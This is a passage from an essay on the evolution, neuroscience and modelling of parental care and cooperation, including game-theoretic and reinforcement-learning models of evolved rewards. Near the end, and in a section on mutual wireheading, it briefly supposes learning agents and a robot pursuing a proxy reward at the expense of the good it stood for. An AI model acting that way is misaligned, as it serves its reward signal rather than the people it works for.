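The centre of the system is the medial preoptic area, a small region at the base of the brain. According to *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (Jamieson and Kohl, 2026), damage to this region stops female rats from fetching and grooming pups and building nests, without obviously impairing their movement or senses. Pregnancy hormones prepare the region before birth. In mice, oestradiol and progesterone change how its cells fire and connect, and females late in pregnancy already care for pups as well as mothers do.

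From there, signals reach the ventral tegmental area, whose cells release dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region that is also important for bonding in voles. In *Dopamine dynamics underlying maternal motivation and reward*, Day and Shea describe recordings by Xie and colleagues in which these dopamine cells fired most when a mouse touched and lifted a pup. The response shrank as the mouse got better at fetching pups. When the researchers silenced the cells at the moment of contact, the mouse fetched pups less well on later attempts. These results are what we would expect if dopamine signalled a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Many learning algorithms use this difference to decide what to repeat.

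Mice find caring for pups rewarding, as well as contact with them. Van Hemel trained virgin female mice in 1973 to press levers for pups, and they preferred a lever that gave them a pup they could carry to the nest over one that gave them a pup behind a barrier. The vole experiments did not show that voles find caring for a mate rewarding. Pups' distress calls also activate cells in another brain region, the lateral habenula, that respond to unpleasant things, and damage to that region disrupts fetching. A mouse that retrieves a crying pup may therefore be acting partly to end an unpleasant noise, much as some of Batson's students may have helped Elaine to relieve their own distress.

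Opposing circuits produce avoidance or attack. In one case, two linked groups of cells suppress each other, one promoting care and the other promoting attacks on pups. An animal's reproductive state shifts the balance. Virgin male mice usually attack pups, but many will care for them if researchers remove the organ that detects certain scents on contact. The capacity for care is present in the male's brain even while he attacks pups.

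### Reward as a stand-in for fitness

Between day 8 and day 16, a mother's preference for her pup over cocaine declines, at about the time the pup starts to become less helpless. Her relatedness to the pup stays the same over this period, but how much it needs her and what else she could be doing both change. The decline is roughly what one would expect if the reward stands in for fitness. A mother can't perceive fitness itself, so the reward responds to cues that went along with fitness in the past.

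Some of those cues come from the mother's body and some from the young. *Interaction between Postpartum Stage and Litter Age on Maternal Caregiving* (2018) swapped litters so that mothers one or eight days past birth raised pups of either age. Mothers who had given birth more recently spent more time with young pups than the other mothers did, so the pups' age couldn't explain all of the change in care. The study measured care rather than preference, but it suggests that a mother's behaviour follows something like a timetable, which the pups' condition can adjust.

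A mother's reward from her pups only loosely matches their need for her. On day 10, rat pups still need milk, and their mothers nurse them for more than another week, even though the mothers now tend to prefer cocaine to pups in the choice test. Day and Shea describe experiments in which blocking dopamine reduced fetching and licking but increased nursing. A mother's reward from seeking out her pups can therefore decline while she continues to care for them, because different mechanisms sustain different parts of maternal care.

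### When care goes astray

A cue that stands in for kinship can prompt care even when that care does nothing for the parent's fitness. *Adoption in Eastern Grey Kangaroos* reports that about 3 per cent of young in a wild population were adopted, compared with 0.2 per cent of red squirrel litters. The kangaroo mothers were not close relatives of the young they adopted, adoption didn't improve the young's survival, and it was more common when the population was dense. Adoptive pairs stayed as close together as biological ones. The study concludes that the mothers probably mistook another's young for their own.

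The common cuckoo relies on other birds mistaking its chick for their own. It lays its egg in a smaller bird's nest, and the chick pushes out the host's eggs and begs so fast that it sounds like a whole brood. The host may go on feeding it after it has outgrown the nest. This can happen even when the host's motives are working normally, because a gaping mouth and a begging call were reliable signs of its own young for most of its ancestors, and the cuckoo chick supplies both.

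"Misdirected" here means only that the care doesn't help pass on the carer's genes. *Non-kin adoption in the common vampire bat* reports adoption in 120 mammal species and leaves open whether adopting non-relatives ever increases the adopter's fitness. Human parents who adopt usually know that the child isn't related to them. They want the child to do well, so their care succeeds if the child does, whether or not it helps their genes.

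Mothers can also fail to care for their offspring. *Altered Dopamine Signaling in Naturally Occurring Maternal Neglect* links some cases to disturbed dopamine signalling and suggests that the mother's reward system never made the usual adjustment to offspring. Jamieson and Kohl report that depriving virgin female mice of food, or activating the cells that drive hunger, can also make them neglect or attack pups by inhibiting the preoptic area. Neglect caused by hunger needn't be a malfunction, because a starving mother who abandons a litter she couldn't have raised may live to raise another. Selection can therefore favour neglect even when it is disastrous for the pups. Researchers could distinguish such an adaptation from a malfunction only by measuring the mother's later breeding.

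### Two learners training each other

A baby's cries and smiles change what its parent does, and the parent's responses change the baby. Daniel Filan, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested modelling the pair as two reinforcement learners, agents that learn from reward by trial and error. The baby finds food, comfort, company and some control over its surroundings rewarding, and the parent provides several of these. The parent wants the baby to be fed, rested, happy and not crying, and the baby provides those rewards.

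Night waking shows how this could work. If a baby cries and the parent nurses it, the baby gets milk and the parent gets quiet. These rewards make both crying and nursing more likely the next night. If the parent stops responding, the crying may fade. Haig notes that breastfed babies sleep longer when nobody nurses them at night, although they drink the same milk. In small trials with children with Angelman syndrome, sleep improved dramatically when parents stopped responding to their waking. Parent and child can evidently train each other, and more than one routine can sustain itself.

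Filan left open whether such a pair would reach a good equilibrium, where neither has reason to change its behaviour, and whether the result would be well or terribly aligned. He guessed that many versions would not end in mutual wireheading, where each agent triggers the other's reward signal without doing any of the good the signal stood for. One respondent was more pessimistic and predicted that errors would multiply until the agents needed defences against exploitation and no longer learned from reward alone.

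The standard mathematical guarantees for a single learner don't settle this, because they assume that the rules of the environment stay fixed. Here each learner is a large part of the other's environment and keeps changing. The answer probably depends on how much of each one's reward the other controls. A real baby also gets hungry, which smiling can't fix, and a real parent has to sleep. The answer must also depend on what the rewards measure. A parent who finds silence rewarding could settle into a routine with a baby that has stopped crying because it is content, or with one that has stopped because crying never worked, and would get the same reward in both cases.

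## Cooperation between unrelated partners

Under Hamilton's rule, selection does not favour helping an unrelated animal, because when relatedness is zero no benefit can outweigh the cost. Yet unrelated people trade, share food and return favours, and this may not be unusual among animals. Rilling, Gutman and colleagues (2002), in *A Neural Basis for Social Cooperation*, thought biologists had convincingly shown that unrelated animals exchange favours in only a handful of other species, but Dridi and Akçay (2018), in *Learning to Cooperate*, cite examples from fish, birds, bats and primates. For selection to favour such help, the helper has to get something back.

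### Why cooperation can pay

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner b, where b is greater than c. Each player's payoff is then:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | b − c | −c |
| Player defects | b | 0 |

A player earns c more by defecting, whatever the partner does. If b is 3 and c is 1, two players who both defect get 0 each, but they would get 2 each if they both cooperated. Situations in which each player does better by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate, are called social dilemmas.

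Repetition changes the sums. Suppose that after every round there is a probability δ that the same two players meet again, and that one of them plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other's last move. A partner who always cooperates can expect a total of (b − c)/(1 − δ). A partner who always defects gets b in the first round and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is better if

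δb > c

which has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with the chance of meeting again in place of relatedness. In the example, a chance of more than one in three is enough. This needs an uncertain ending, though. If both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, so neither has anything to lose by defecting in the round before, and the argument runs back to the start.

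Reputation can have the same effect as repetition when two players will never meet again. If others see who helped and who refused, and help only those who have helped, a player who refuses keeps c now but loses future help from third parties. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity, and they call the exchange between two regular partners direct reciprocity. Reputation is harder to maintain because observers have to distinguish a player who refused out of selfishness from one who refused to help a cheat.

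Tit-for-tat is a rule of behaviour and implies nothing about motive. An animal could follow it out of habit, because it calculates future gains, or because it enjoys cooperating with a partner who also cooperates.

### Inherited rewards

Dridi and Akçay asked which rewards would evolve in animals that have to learn how to treat a partner. In their model, members of a large population meet at random and stay in the same pair for life, playing the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Each individual inherits four numbers, the rewards it gets from the four possible outcomes. A reward can be negative, which makes the animal less likely to repeat what it just did. The rewards determine what the animal learns and need not resemble the payoffs b − c, −c, b and 0, which determine how many offspring it leaves.

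An individual keeps a running value V for each of its two actions. After taking action a while its partner takes action x, it updates the value of a and leaves the other value alone:

new V(a) = old V(a) + γ u(a, x)

Here u(a, x) is its inherited reward for that outcome, and γ is a learning rate that shrinks as the game goes on, so the early rounds matter most. It then cooperates with probability

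exp(λV(C)) / [exp(λV(C)) + exp(λV(D))]

where C is cooperating, D is defecting, and a higher λ means that it chooses the action with the higher value more consistently. Take an animal that starts with both values at 0 and so cooperates half the time, with λ at 2 and γ at ½. If both players cooperate and its reward for that is 2, V(C) rises to 1 and its chance of cooperating next time is 88 per cent. If its partner exploits it and its reward for that is −1, V(C) falls to −½ and the chance drops to 27 per cent.

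A pair can settle permanently into an outcome only if both partners find it rewarding. If either finds it unpleasant, each occurrence makes that partner less likely to repeat its action. What a pair learns therefore depends mainly on which of the eight rewards, four for each partner, are positive.

Dridi and Akçay first let four types compete. The table gives the outcomes each type finds rewarding and its payoff per round once learning has finished.

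| Type | Finds rewarding | Payoff with its own type | Payoff with Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Mutual cooperation, exploiting the partner | b − c or 0 | 0 |
| Manipulator | Mutual cooperation, exploiting the partner | b − c | Between −c and 0 |
| Other-regard | Mutual cooperation, being exploited | b − c | −c |
| Selfish | Exploiting the partner, mutual defection | 0 | 0 |

Realistic animals are indifferent to mutual defection, as the payoff of 0 would suggest, so two of them can get stuck in it after a bad start. A Manipulator finds mutual defection unpleasant and keeps trying to cooperate. This prevents two Manipulators from getting stuck, but a Manipulator loses some payoff when its partner is Selfish.

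A population of Other-regard animals does well on its own, but any of the other three types can invade it, because an Other-regard animal finds cooperating rewarding even when its partner gives nothing back. Paired with a Selfish animal, it loses c every round, and the reward it gets from cooperating reinforces the behaviour. People worry about similar exploitation of an agent devoted to another's good, and here selection removes the exploited animals.

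In a mixed population, Other-regard can survive only alongside Realistic, and only if Realistic cooperates with it more often than with its own type. With b at 3 and c at 1, suppose two Realistic animals end up cooperating 60 per cent of the time, which gives them 1.2 each on average. An Other-regard animal paired with a Realistic one gets 1.7 if they end up cooperating 90 per cent of the time and the Realistic animal exploits it the rest of the time, so Other-regard can spread. At 70 per cent it gets only 1.1 and can't. Its willingness to cooperate has to lead its partner to cooperate often enough to make up for the times when the partner learns to exploit it.

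Selfish is also unstable in this four-way contest. A Realistic newcomer learns to defect against Selfish animals, so it loses nothing to them, and two Realistic animals that meet may learn to cooperate. Realistic can be stable when b is small relative to c, and Manipulator can be stable under conditions that partly overlap with these.

### Letting all four rewards evolve

Dridi and Akçay then ran simulations in which mutation could change any of the four rewards. Populations moved between several types rather than settling on one, and the successful types fell mostly into two groups. Animals in the first group found mutual cooperation rewarding and being exploited unpleasant. They learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, rather like tit-for-tat. Animals in the second group were Selfish. As b rose relative to c, both cooperation and the rewards that favoured it became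 more common.

Selfish nevertheless accounted for roughly 15 to 20 per cent of the time at every ratio of b to c, and at high ratios it was the most common type. It has only one thing to learn, and few other types can invade it. In games of 150 or 50 rounds, conditional cooperators had time to discover that a Selfish partner would never cooperate. In games of 10 rounds they often ran out of time, and Selfish was the most common type at every ratio. A short relationship may end before an animal benefits from learning whom to trust.

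On average, the evolved rewards made mutual defection the most rewarding of the four outcomes, although it is only third best for fitness. This distorted reward protects an animal because one that finds mutual defection rewarding quickly learns to stop cooperating with a Selfish partner. As with the mother rat's declining interest in her pups, the reward only had to produce behaviour that worked well enough in the past.

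A last set of simulations comes closest to the care weights defined earlier. Dridi and Akçay made each reward depend on the animal's own payoff and its partner's, with three inherited numbers:

u = own payoff + α × (partner's payoff) + β × (own payoff + k)(partner's payoff + k) + g × (gap between the two payoffs)

The constant k keeps both brackets positive. The number α is an ordinary care weight, since it always adds the same share of the partner's payoff. When β is positive, the animal cares more about its partner's payoff the better it is doing itself. A negative g means the animal dislikes inequality.

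When b was low relative to c, α was negative on average, so animals found their partners' success unpleasant. As b rose, α moved closer to zero but never became positive. β stayed near zero until b passed a threshold, then jumped to about 0.5. The concern for others that evolved was therefore mostly the kind that shrinks when the animal itself does badly.

Even this concern did not make mutual cooperation more common. The animals that evolved at high b found all four outcomes rewarding to some degree, so a pair could settle into any of them. Mutual defection became rarer, but it was replaced by one partner cooperating while the other defected. This increased both the total amount of helping and the amount that went unreturned.

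### Caring that a partner can detect

Economists and biologists have also modelled how preferences evolve when individuals do not learn. In these models, each individual inherits a utility function and acts on it, and the resulting payoffs determine how many offspring it has. The main finding, as Dridi and Akçay summarise it, is that concern for others can be stable if individuals can observe each other's preferences before they act. If they cannot, selection leads to individuals that want exactly what increases their own number of offspring.

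Suppose one individual starts to care about others in a population of people who don't. If nobody can tell, her partners treat her as they would have anyway, so she loses c by helping them and leaves fewer offspring. If they can tell, some of them may cooperate with her because they know she will cooperate too, and she gets b − c where others get 0. Selection then favours her concern for others because it changes how they behave, even though she may feel it entirely for their sake.

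The result about hidden preferences applies to anonymous partners who meet once and at random. Relatives who interact are more likely than strangers to share an inherited concern, which can also make caring stable. Partners who meet repeatedly reveal their preferences through their actions. This is how the learners in Dridi and Akçay's model come to treat cooperators and defectors differently without representing a partner's motives.

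Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025), built an agent called the "Bayesian Reciprocator". It maximises its own payoff plus each other player's payoff multiplied by a care weight. This weight is the probability the agent assigns to that player having the same utility function as itself, and the agent updates it as that player acts.

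In one game, a donor can pay 1 to give another player 3. The agent initially assumes a 50 per cent chance that a stranger is like itself and weights the stranger's gain by that probability. Helping therefore scores −1 + ½ × 3 = +½, so the agent helps. If the stranger gives nothing when their turn comes, the agent lowers the probability, and it stops helping once the probability falls below one in three. It lowers the probability less if it had refused first, because the stranger may have been retaliating. The agent can also learn from watching how players treat others, so the same design produces both direct and indirect reciprocity. In evolutionary simulations, it outcompeted fixed rules such as tit-for-tat and sustained cooperation across a wider range of games and error rates.

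Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the agent a parochial cooperator because it values only players of its own type. Taken literally, their formula gives no weight to a player known to be an unconditional altruist, since an altruist's utility function differs from the agent's. In practice, the agent has trouble telling altruists from players of its own type. A designer who wanted a machine to care about people could not simply adopt this rule, because the machine would value only people who resembled it.

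### Brain activity during mutual cooperation

If selection made mutual cooperation rewarding in people, their brains might respond to it as they do to other rewards. Rilling and colleagues scanned 36 women, 19 in one experiment and 17 in another, while they played repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money with a partner outside the scanner. The partner was another woman playing as she liked, a woman working with the experimenters, or, unknown to the player, a computer program. The scanner measured changes in blood oxygen, which roughly indicate how active each part of the brain is.

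Mutual cooperation was the most common outcome when the partner played freely, occurring in about 11 of 20 rounds. Nearly four times in five, the next round was also mutual cooperation. It came with more activity in several brain regions that respond to rewards, including the nucleus accumbens, which is central to bonding in voles. Rilling and colleagues compared the responses at one point in this area in the 61 sessions where all four outcomes occurred. Mutual cooperation produced the largest response in 30 sessions, mutual defection in 19, and each of the two unequal outcomes in 6. Women also showed more activity there when they earned $2 by mutual cooperation than when they earned $2 without a partner.

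The response could reflect expected income, since a pair that has just cooperated will probably go on earning. A comparison in the second experiment counts against this. The women always played against the same computer strategy, but sometimes believed it was a person. When they knew it was a computer, mutual cooperation did not noticeably activate this region, although it still activated part of the frontal cortex. However, they cooperated less with a known computer, which left fewer rounds of mutual cooperation to measure, and finding an effect in one condition but not the other is weaker evidence than directly testing the difference.

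When asked afterwards, the women usually described mutual cooperation as the most satisfying outcome, even though exploiting their partner paid better. Some said that exploiting her made them feel guilty, and others said it would provoke her to defect and cost them money later. Only the first motive involves the partner's welfare, but both would make mutual cooperation feel better than exploitation, so the scans can't distinguish between them.

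Later imaging studies have found broadly the same regions involved. Thompson, Nahmias and colleagues (2021), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma paradigm provides a neurobiological framework*, counted at least 42 scanning studies that used the game, but only seven that set out to explain how healthy people play it. In those seven, reward regions were active when a partner cooperated, and regions linked to fear and aversion were active when a partner defected. Thompson's own 31 participants cooperated less than Rilling's, in 45 per cent of rounds with a supposed human and 35 per cent with a computer. Mutual cooperation can evidently be rewarding, but not so rewarding that people always pursue it.

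### Is it generosity or confusion?

Much of the evidence that people care about strangers comes from public-goods games, which extend the prisoner's dilemma to groups. In a typical version, each of four players gets 20 units of money and decides how many to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each unit a player contributes returns 0.4 to that player and 1.6 to the group. A player who wants only money should contribute nothing. Players usually contribute about half at first and less as the game is repeated.

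On the usual interpretation, many players are conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do and stop when they find others give less. The biologists Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West propose instead that many players don't understand at first that contributing loses them money, and learn this from their earnings.

The two explanations predict different rates of decline. In a large group, or when the return from the fund is high, a player's earnings depend mostly on what others contribute, so it is hard to notice that one's own contributions lose money. In 2021 Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, measured a player's influence over their own earnings as

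(1 − m) / [(1 − m) + m(N − 1)]

where N is the size of the group and m is what a player gets back from each unit contributed. They had 216 people put money into a "black box" without knowing that it was a public-goods game or that other people were involved. In groups of three with m at 0.4, influence is 43 per cent, and contributions fell from 46 to 15 per cent over 16 rounds. With groups of twelve, or with m at 0.8, influence was only 11 or 12 per cent, and contributions ended just above half. Across 237 published games with 17,940 players, contributions likewise fell faster where influence was greater.

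They also examined ten games in which m was above 1, so that contributing everything was best for both the player and the group. An altruist and an egoist would both contribute everything if they understood the game. Players began by contributing 66 per cent on average. Misunderstanding seems the more natural explanation for the shortfall, though some players may have held back out of spite.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, varied what 616 people in Switzerland learned after each round. Over nine rounds, contributions fell from 49 to 18 per cent among those who saw only their own earnings, and from 47 to 29 per cent among those who saw only their groupmates' contributions. Contributions also fell faster when players saw earnings as well as their groupmates' contributions, although a player who understood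 the rules could have worked out those earnings. Before the main game, 82 per cent had contributed money in a round with computers that played at random, where nobody else could benefit. When asked about their motives with human partners, 54 per cent said they wanted as much money as possible for themselves, 28 per cent wanted equal outcomes, 12 per cent wanted to help the group, and 6 per cent wanted to earn more than others.

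Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022), in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, tested conditional cooperation by asking 845 people how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by their groupmates. When the groupmates were human, 76 per cent gave more if the others gave more, and 69 per cent did the same when the groupmates were computers. Only 7 per cent cooperated conditionally with people and gave computers nothing, as a fair-minded player who understood the game would.

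That 7 per cent probably understates how many people care about fairness, because the test counts anyone who misunderstands the payoffs as confused, even if they also want to be fair. Burton-Chellew and colleagues also acknowledge that people may be so used to cooperating that they do it even with a computer, much as a warbler feeds a cuckoo. They reply that if habit is responsible, laboratory experiments with strangers can't reveal people's preferences either.

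In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained players more thoroughly before two experiments. By their own test, no more than 4 per cent misunderstood the game. Players contributed significantly more when playing with people than with computers, and the mix of player types also differed. The researchers conclude that concern for others matters a great deal, and that social norms may explain why people give anything to computers.

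In their reply, *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) point out that 74 per cent of the players in one of these experiments failed a different question, which Burton-Chellew's team had used earlier. It asks whether the contribution that earns a player most in a given round depends on what the others contribute. It doesn't, but someone who thinks that others will see and respond to a contribution within the round might say that it does. Wang's team found no link between wrong answers and behaviour, but their sample was only 72. In an experiment by Fosgaard and colleagues with 2,042 people, about 40 per cent got a question like Wang's wrong, and they behaved differently from the rest.

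Learning from earnings doesn't fully explain contributions. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) compared the standard game with one in which players had little information, and found that simple learning could not reproduce the pattern of contributions usually attributed to conditional cooperators. But anyone who gives because of a fixed care weight should give more when each unit does others more good, and in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (2024), participants did not. Only 2.8 per cent reported not fully understanding the task, but people who misunderstand a game often don't know it.

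Confusion probably accounts for a large part of the giving in these games and much of its decline. Some social motive remains, since even in the experiment with 845 people, participants contributed 11 per cent less to computers than to humans. But this difference is a poor measure of how much people care, because habits and misunderstandings could affect both amounts.

### How conditional is it?

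Evolved cooperation between unrelated partners seems to be mostly conditional. The best reason to think so comes from models in which an animal is open to exploitation if its rewards make it help regardless of what its partner does, but is protected if they respond to the partner's behaviour. The laboratory evidence from people is less secure than it once looked, because most people who appear to be conditional cooperators also cooperate conditionally with computers. Rilling's study of women provides some support, since mutual cooperation with a freely playing partner became less common in the last rounds, when there was little left to gain from the partner's goodwill.

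Batson's experiment with Elaine and the electric shocks is the strongest evidence against making cooperation entirely conditional, because she could not repay anyone. After two rounds of shocks, some students were free to leave, while others would have had to watch eight more. The proportions who offered to take her place, with 11 students in each group, were:

| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
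|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | 18% | 64% |
| High empathy | 91% | 82% |

The low-empathy students helped mainly when they couldn't get away, as if they wanted relief from watching Elaine suffer. Most high-empathy students helped whether or not they could get away. This is evidence that they weren't seeking relief from the sight of her suffering or repayment from her, but they could still have wanted to escape guilt.

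Even so, the high-empathy students' help depended on believing that Elaine shared their values. The Bayesian Reciprocator also requires similarity before it gives any weight to another player's payoff. A tendency to care about people like oneself could have evolved because such people were more likely to return help, and it could still lead someone to help a stranger on a screen who will never help them in return.

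## Artificial agents whose reward functions evolve

In Dridi and Akçay's model, an animal cooperated by choosing one of two actions and received its reward immediately. The rewards of real cooperation often take longer to arrive. Someone who clears an irrigation ditch may work for days before any crops improve, and the neighbours' crops improve as much as their own. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior*, simulated problems of this kind with agents that learn to move around a small world from what they see on a screen. Selection shaped part of the agents' reward function, and the agents learned how to act from the rewards they received, so the simulations directly test whether a reward for others' success can evolve.

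### Cleanup and Harvest

Wang and colleagues used two games, each played by five agents on a grid for 1,000 time steps. An agent sees only the area around it and gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. It can also fine another agent, which lowers its own reward by 1 and the other agent's by 50.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field while waste builds up in a body of water elsewhere. The dirtier the water, the more slowly apples grow, and past a certain point none grow at all. An agent has to leave the field to clean the water, and gets no reward for cleaning. Each episode begins with no apples and water too dirty for any to grow, so the agents have nothing to eat unless at least one of them cleans.

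In Harvest, apples grow back faster where other apples remain nearby, and they don't grow back at all once a patch is bare. The group does best if every agent leaves some apples in each patch, but an agent that holds back may lose those apples to another agent.

Each agent's total reward is its own apples, minus fines, plus an inner reward u that depends on how well all five agents have been doing:

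u = v₁ × max(0, w₁·f + b₁) + v₂ × max(0, w₂·f + b₂)

Here f is a list of five scores, one for each agent. An agent's score rises by 1 when it eats an apple and shrinks by 2.5 per cent at every step, so an apple counts for half as much after about 27 steps. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each agent's score counts, b₁ and b₂ are thresholds, and v₁ and v₂ set whether the result raises or lowers the agent's reward. If v₁ is positive and v₂ is zero, the agent finds others' apples rewarding, much as it would with a positive care weight. If v₁ and v₂ are both zero, it learns only from its own apples and fines.

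Learning never changes these numbers. During its life, an agent learns to get as much total reward as it can, using a second, much larger neural network that controls its movements. Selection then copies the fitter agents, with occasional mutations in the inner reward. In the basic version, an agent's fitness is its own average score in apples and fines, without the inner reward, so an agent can't become fitter just by evolving an inner reward that is easy to get. Copies also inherit what the parent has learned, unlike the young of real animals.

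### Why random mixing fails

Wang and colleagues kept a population of 50 agents and drew five for each episode. They varied who played together and whether each agent had its own inner reward:

| Players in an episode | Inner reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 0 | 400 |
| Random | Each has its own | No better | Moderately better |
| Similarly cooperative | None | No better | No better |
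| Similarly cooperative | Each has its own | Very high | Very high |
| Random | All five share one | About as high | About as high |

The scores are group totals, and the paper plots the later ones as curves without giving numbers. In Harvest, a group scores 400 if everyone picks apples as fast as possible. In Cleanup, the agents without an inner reward ended up with nothing to eat.

An invented example shows why an inner reward didn't help when agents mixed at random. Suppose that an agent's spell of cleaning produces 10 extra apples, which the five agents share equally, but the cleaner misses 4 apples it would otherwise have picked. The group gains 6 apples. Each of the others gains 2, but the cleaner loses 2 overall. An agent that enjoys others' success is more likely to clean but no more likely to have cleaners as companions, so it has lower fitness than an agent without that enjoyment,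 and selection removes the enjoyment.

Wang and colleagues changed this calculation by ranking the agents by how cooperative they had recently been and matching similar ones together. They measured cooperation by time spent cleaning in Cleanup and by collecting less than average in Harvest. In the example, five cleaners each get 5 × 2 − 4 = 6 apples, while agents in a group without cleaners get none, so selection now favours an inner reward that leads to cleaning. Matching had no effect without the inner reward, presumably because agents that learned only from their own apples were unlikely to discover that cleaning was worthwhile.

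Matching needs an honest signal of who cooperates, which agents in such games don't normally have. The other successful arrangement doesn't need such a signal because it gives all five agents the same inner reward for an episode. Reward networks and movement networks evolve separately. Selection copies a movement network if its own agent did well, and a reward network if the five agents together did well. In the example, a reward network earns a total of 30 if it leads all five agents to clean and 0 if it leads none of them to.

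This worked even though the players met at random. But all five had the same reward function, so no agent could gain by having a more selfish one than its companions, which is the usual obstacle to altruism. Wang and colleagues suggest that a shared reward could represent a cultural norm, which spreads because groups that hold it do well. That seems reasonable for people, but the result is weaker than showing that generosity can evolve among strangers who each inherit their own reward functions.

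### What kind of concern evolved

The shared rewards that evolved differed between the games. In Cleanup, one of the two v's ended up near zero. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that it was enough for agents to find others' success rewarding. In Dridi and Akçay's simulations, by contrast, the ordinary care weight never became positive on average, probably because selection acted on each animal's own payoff. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, it acted on the group's total.

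In Harvest, both v's became large, with opposite signs. A reward of this shape can make others' apples pleasant up to a point and unpleasant beyond it. Wang and colleagues suggest that Harvest may have needed a more complicated reward to stop agents from picking too much. An agent that simply enjoyed its companions' apples might still enjoy them when its companions picked too many.

Agents with the shared reward divided the apples very evenly in Harvest, but shares in Cleanup were generally less equal, even when the group did well. Perhaps some agents did more of the cleaning while others ate. This can't be seen from the group score, and an agent that is rewarded when others get apples has less reason to stop cleaning.

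Wang and colleagues also tried an inner reward based on what the other agents expected to get rather than what they had recently received. It generally did worse and was less stable, probably because agents' expectations were useless until they had learned to predict their rewards. Even in the better version, each agent knew the others' rewards exactly. Animals and people must rely on smiles, complaints and other signs, which may be missing or faked, so the simulations leave out one of the hardest parts of caring about somebody.

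### Rewards weighted by genetic similarity

Relatives are a natural case of agents that share reward functions, because they inherit many of the same genes. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, leave out the evolution and put kinship directly into the reward. Each agent has a genotype, a string of numbers that stand for genes. The similarity h between two agents is the fraction of positions at which their strings match. Each agent's inclusive reward is

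r_i* = r_i + Σ h_ij r_j

where r_i is its own payoff and the sum runs over all the other agents. This is the care-weight formula with genetic similarity as the weight.

Take two agents with genotypes 1111 and 1110. They match at three positions out of four, so h is ¾. If they play a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 3, each agent's inclusive reward is:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
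|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 + ¾ × 2 = 3.5 | −1 + ¾ × 3 = 1.25 |
| Agent defects | 3 + ¾ × (−1) = 2.25 | 0 |

Cooperating is now better by 1.25 whatever the partner does, so the dilemma disappears. If the agents matched at only one position, h would be ¼. If the partner cooperated, cooperating would then give 2.5 and defecting 2.75; if the partner defected, cooperating would give −0.25 and defecting 0. Both agents would therefore defect. In general, an agent does better by cooperating when hb > c, which has the form of Hamilton's rule.

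Rosseau and colleagues tested the inclusive reward on 64 agents, one for every possible string of six genes with two variants each. Each agent could recognise the others but didn't know their genes, so it had to learn by trial and error how to treat each one. The agents learned to cooperate with those whose genetic similarity to them exceeded c/b. Without the inclusive reward, they all learned to defect. In a second experiment, the agents couldn't tell each other apart, so each needed a single policy for everyone. They cooperated more when they interacted mostly with agents that had the same genes, and when the benefit was large relative to the cost.

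These results confirm that simple learners can find the behaviour the reward favours, but they don't show that such a reward would evolve, because the researchers chose it. Similarity also differs from relatedness. Two random strings with two variants per gene match at half their positions on average, so an agent gives a typical stranger a weight of ½, whereas an unrelated animal would have a weight of 0 under Hamilton's rule. With b at 3 and c at 1, each of the 64 agents should cooperate with at least 42 of them, counting itself.

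The weights also needn't divide agents into teams. Suppose agent A shares 60 per cent of its genes with B and with C, while B and C share only 20 per cent with each other. If resources are so scarce that agents help only those that share more than half their genes, A will help both while B and C fight. Rosseau and colleagues suggest that A might then learn to mediate, or might join one side to destroy the other. They have not yet shown this, but propose looking for it in richer worlds.

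Under this formula, an agent never stops counting its own reward. It gives even an identical twin's payoff only as much weight as its own, so it still has a reason to object if the twin takes everything and gains less than the agent loses.

### Two analogies between evolution and training

People who compare evolution with machine learning usually use one of two analogies. In the engineer analogy, evolution produces an animal's reward function as an engineer produces an AI's, and the animal's learning during its life corresponds to the AI's training. In the training analogy, evolution shapes human values as training shapes an AI's learned motives, and nothing in particular corresponds to what a person learns in childhood.

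Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, describe evolution in the first way. Evolution slowly changes the reward function, and learning quickly changes behaviour to get more reward. They call a reward function aligned with evolution when maximising it also maximises fitness. Adapting an idea of Singh's, they define the best reward function for an agent that learns in an otherwise unchanging world as

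R* = arg max_R E[F(h_R)]

where h_R is the series of changes in the agent's behaviour as it learns from R, and F is the resulting fitness. The formula judges a reward function by what a learner does with it, so the best one, like the distorted rewards that evolved in Dridi and Akçay's simulations, needn't look like fitness.

If the engineer analogy holds, then an engineer could get a caring agent by finding the right reward function, perhaps by testing many and keeping those that produce good behaviour. Wang and colleagues did roughly this for two games. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who wants to model an AI's reward system on the human one, relies on the same analogy. An engineer has some advantages over natural selection, such as being able to change a reward before anything goes wrong.

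The analogy also predicts that even a careful engineer may reward the wrong thing. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix what people ultimately want with what they believe will help them get it. Someone who wants a robot to keep an elderly man from being lonely might reward it for visiting him. The robot would then get the same reward even when he wanted to be alone.

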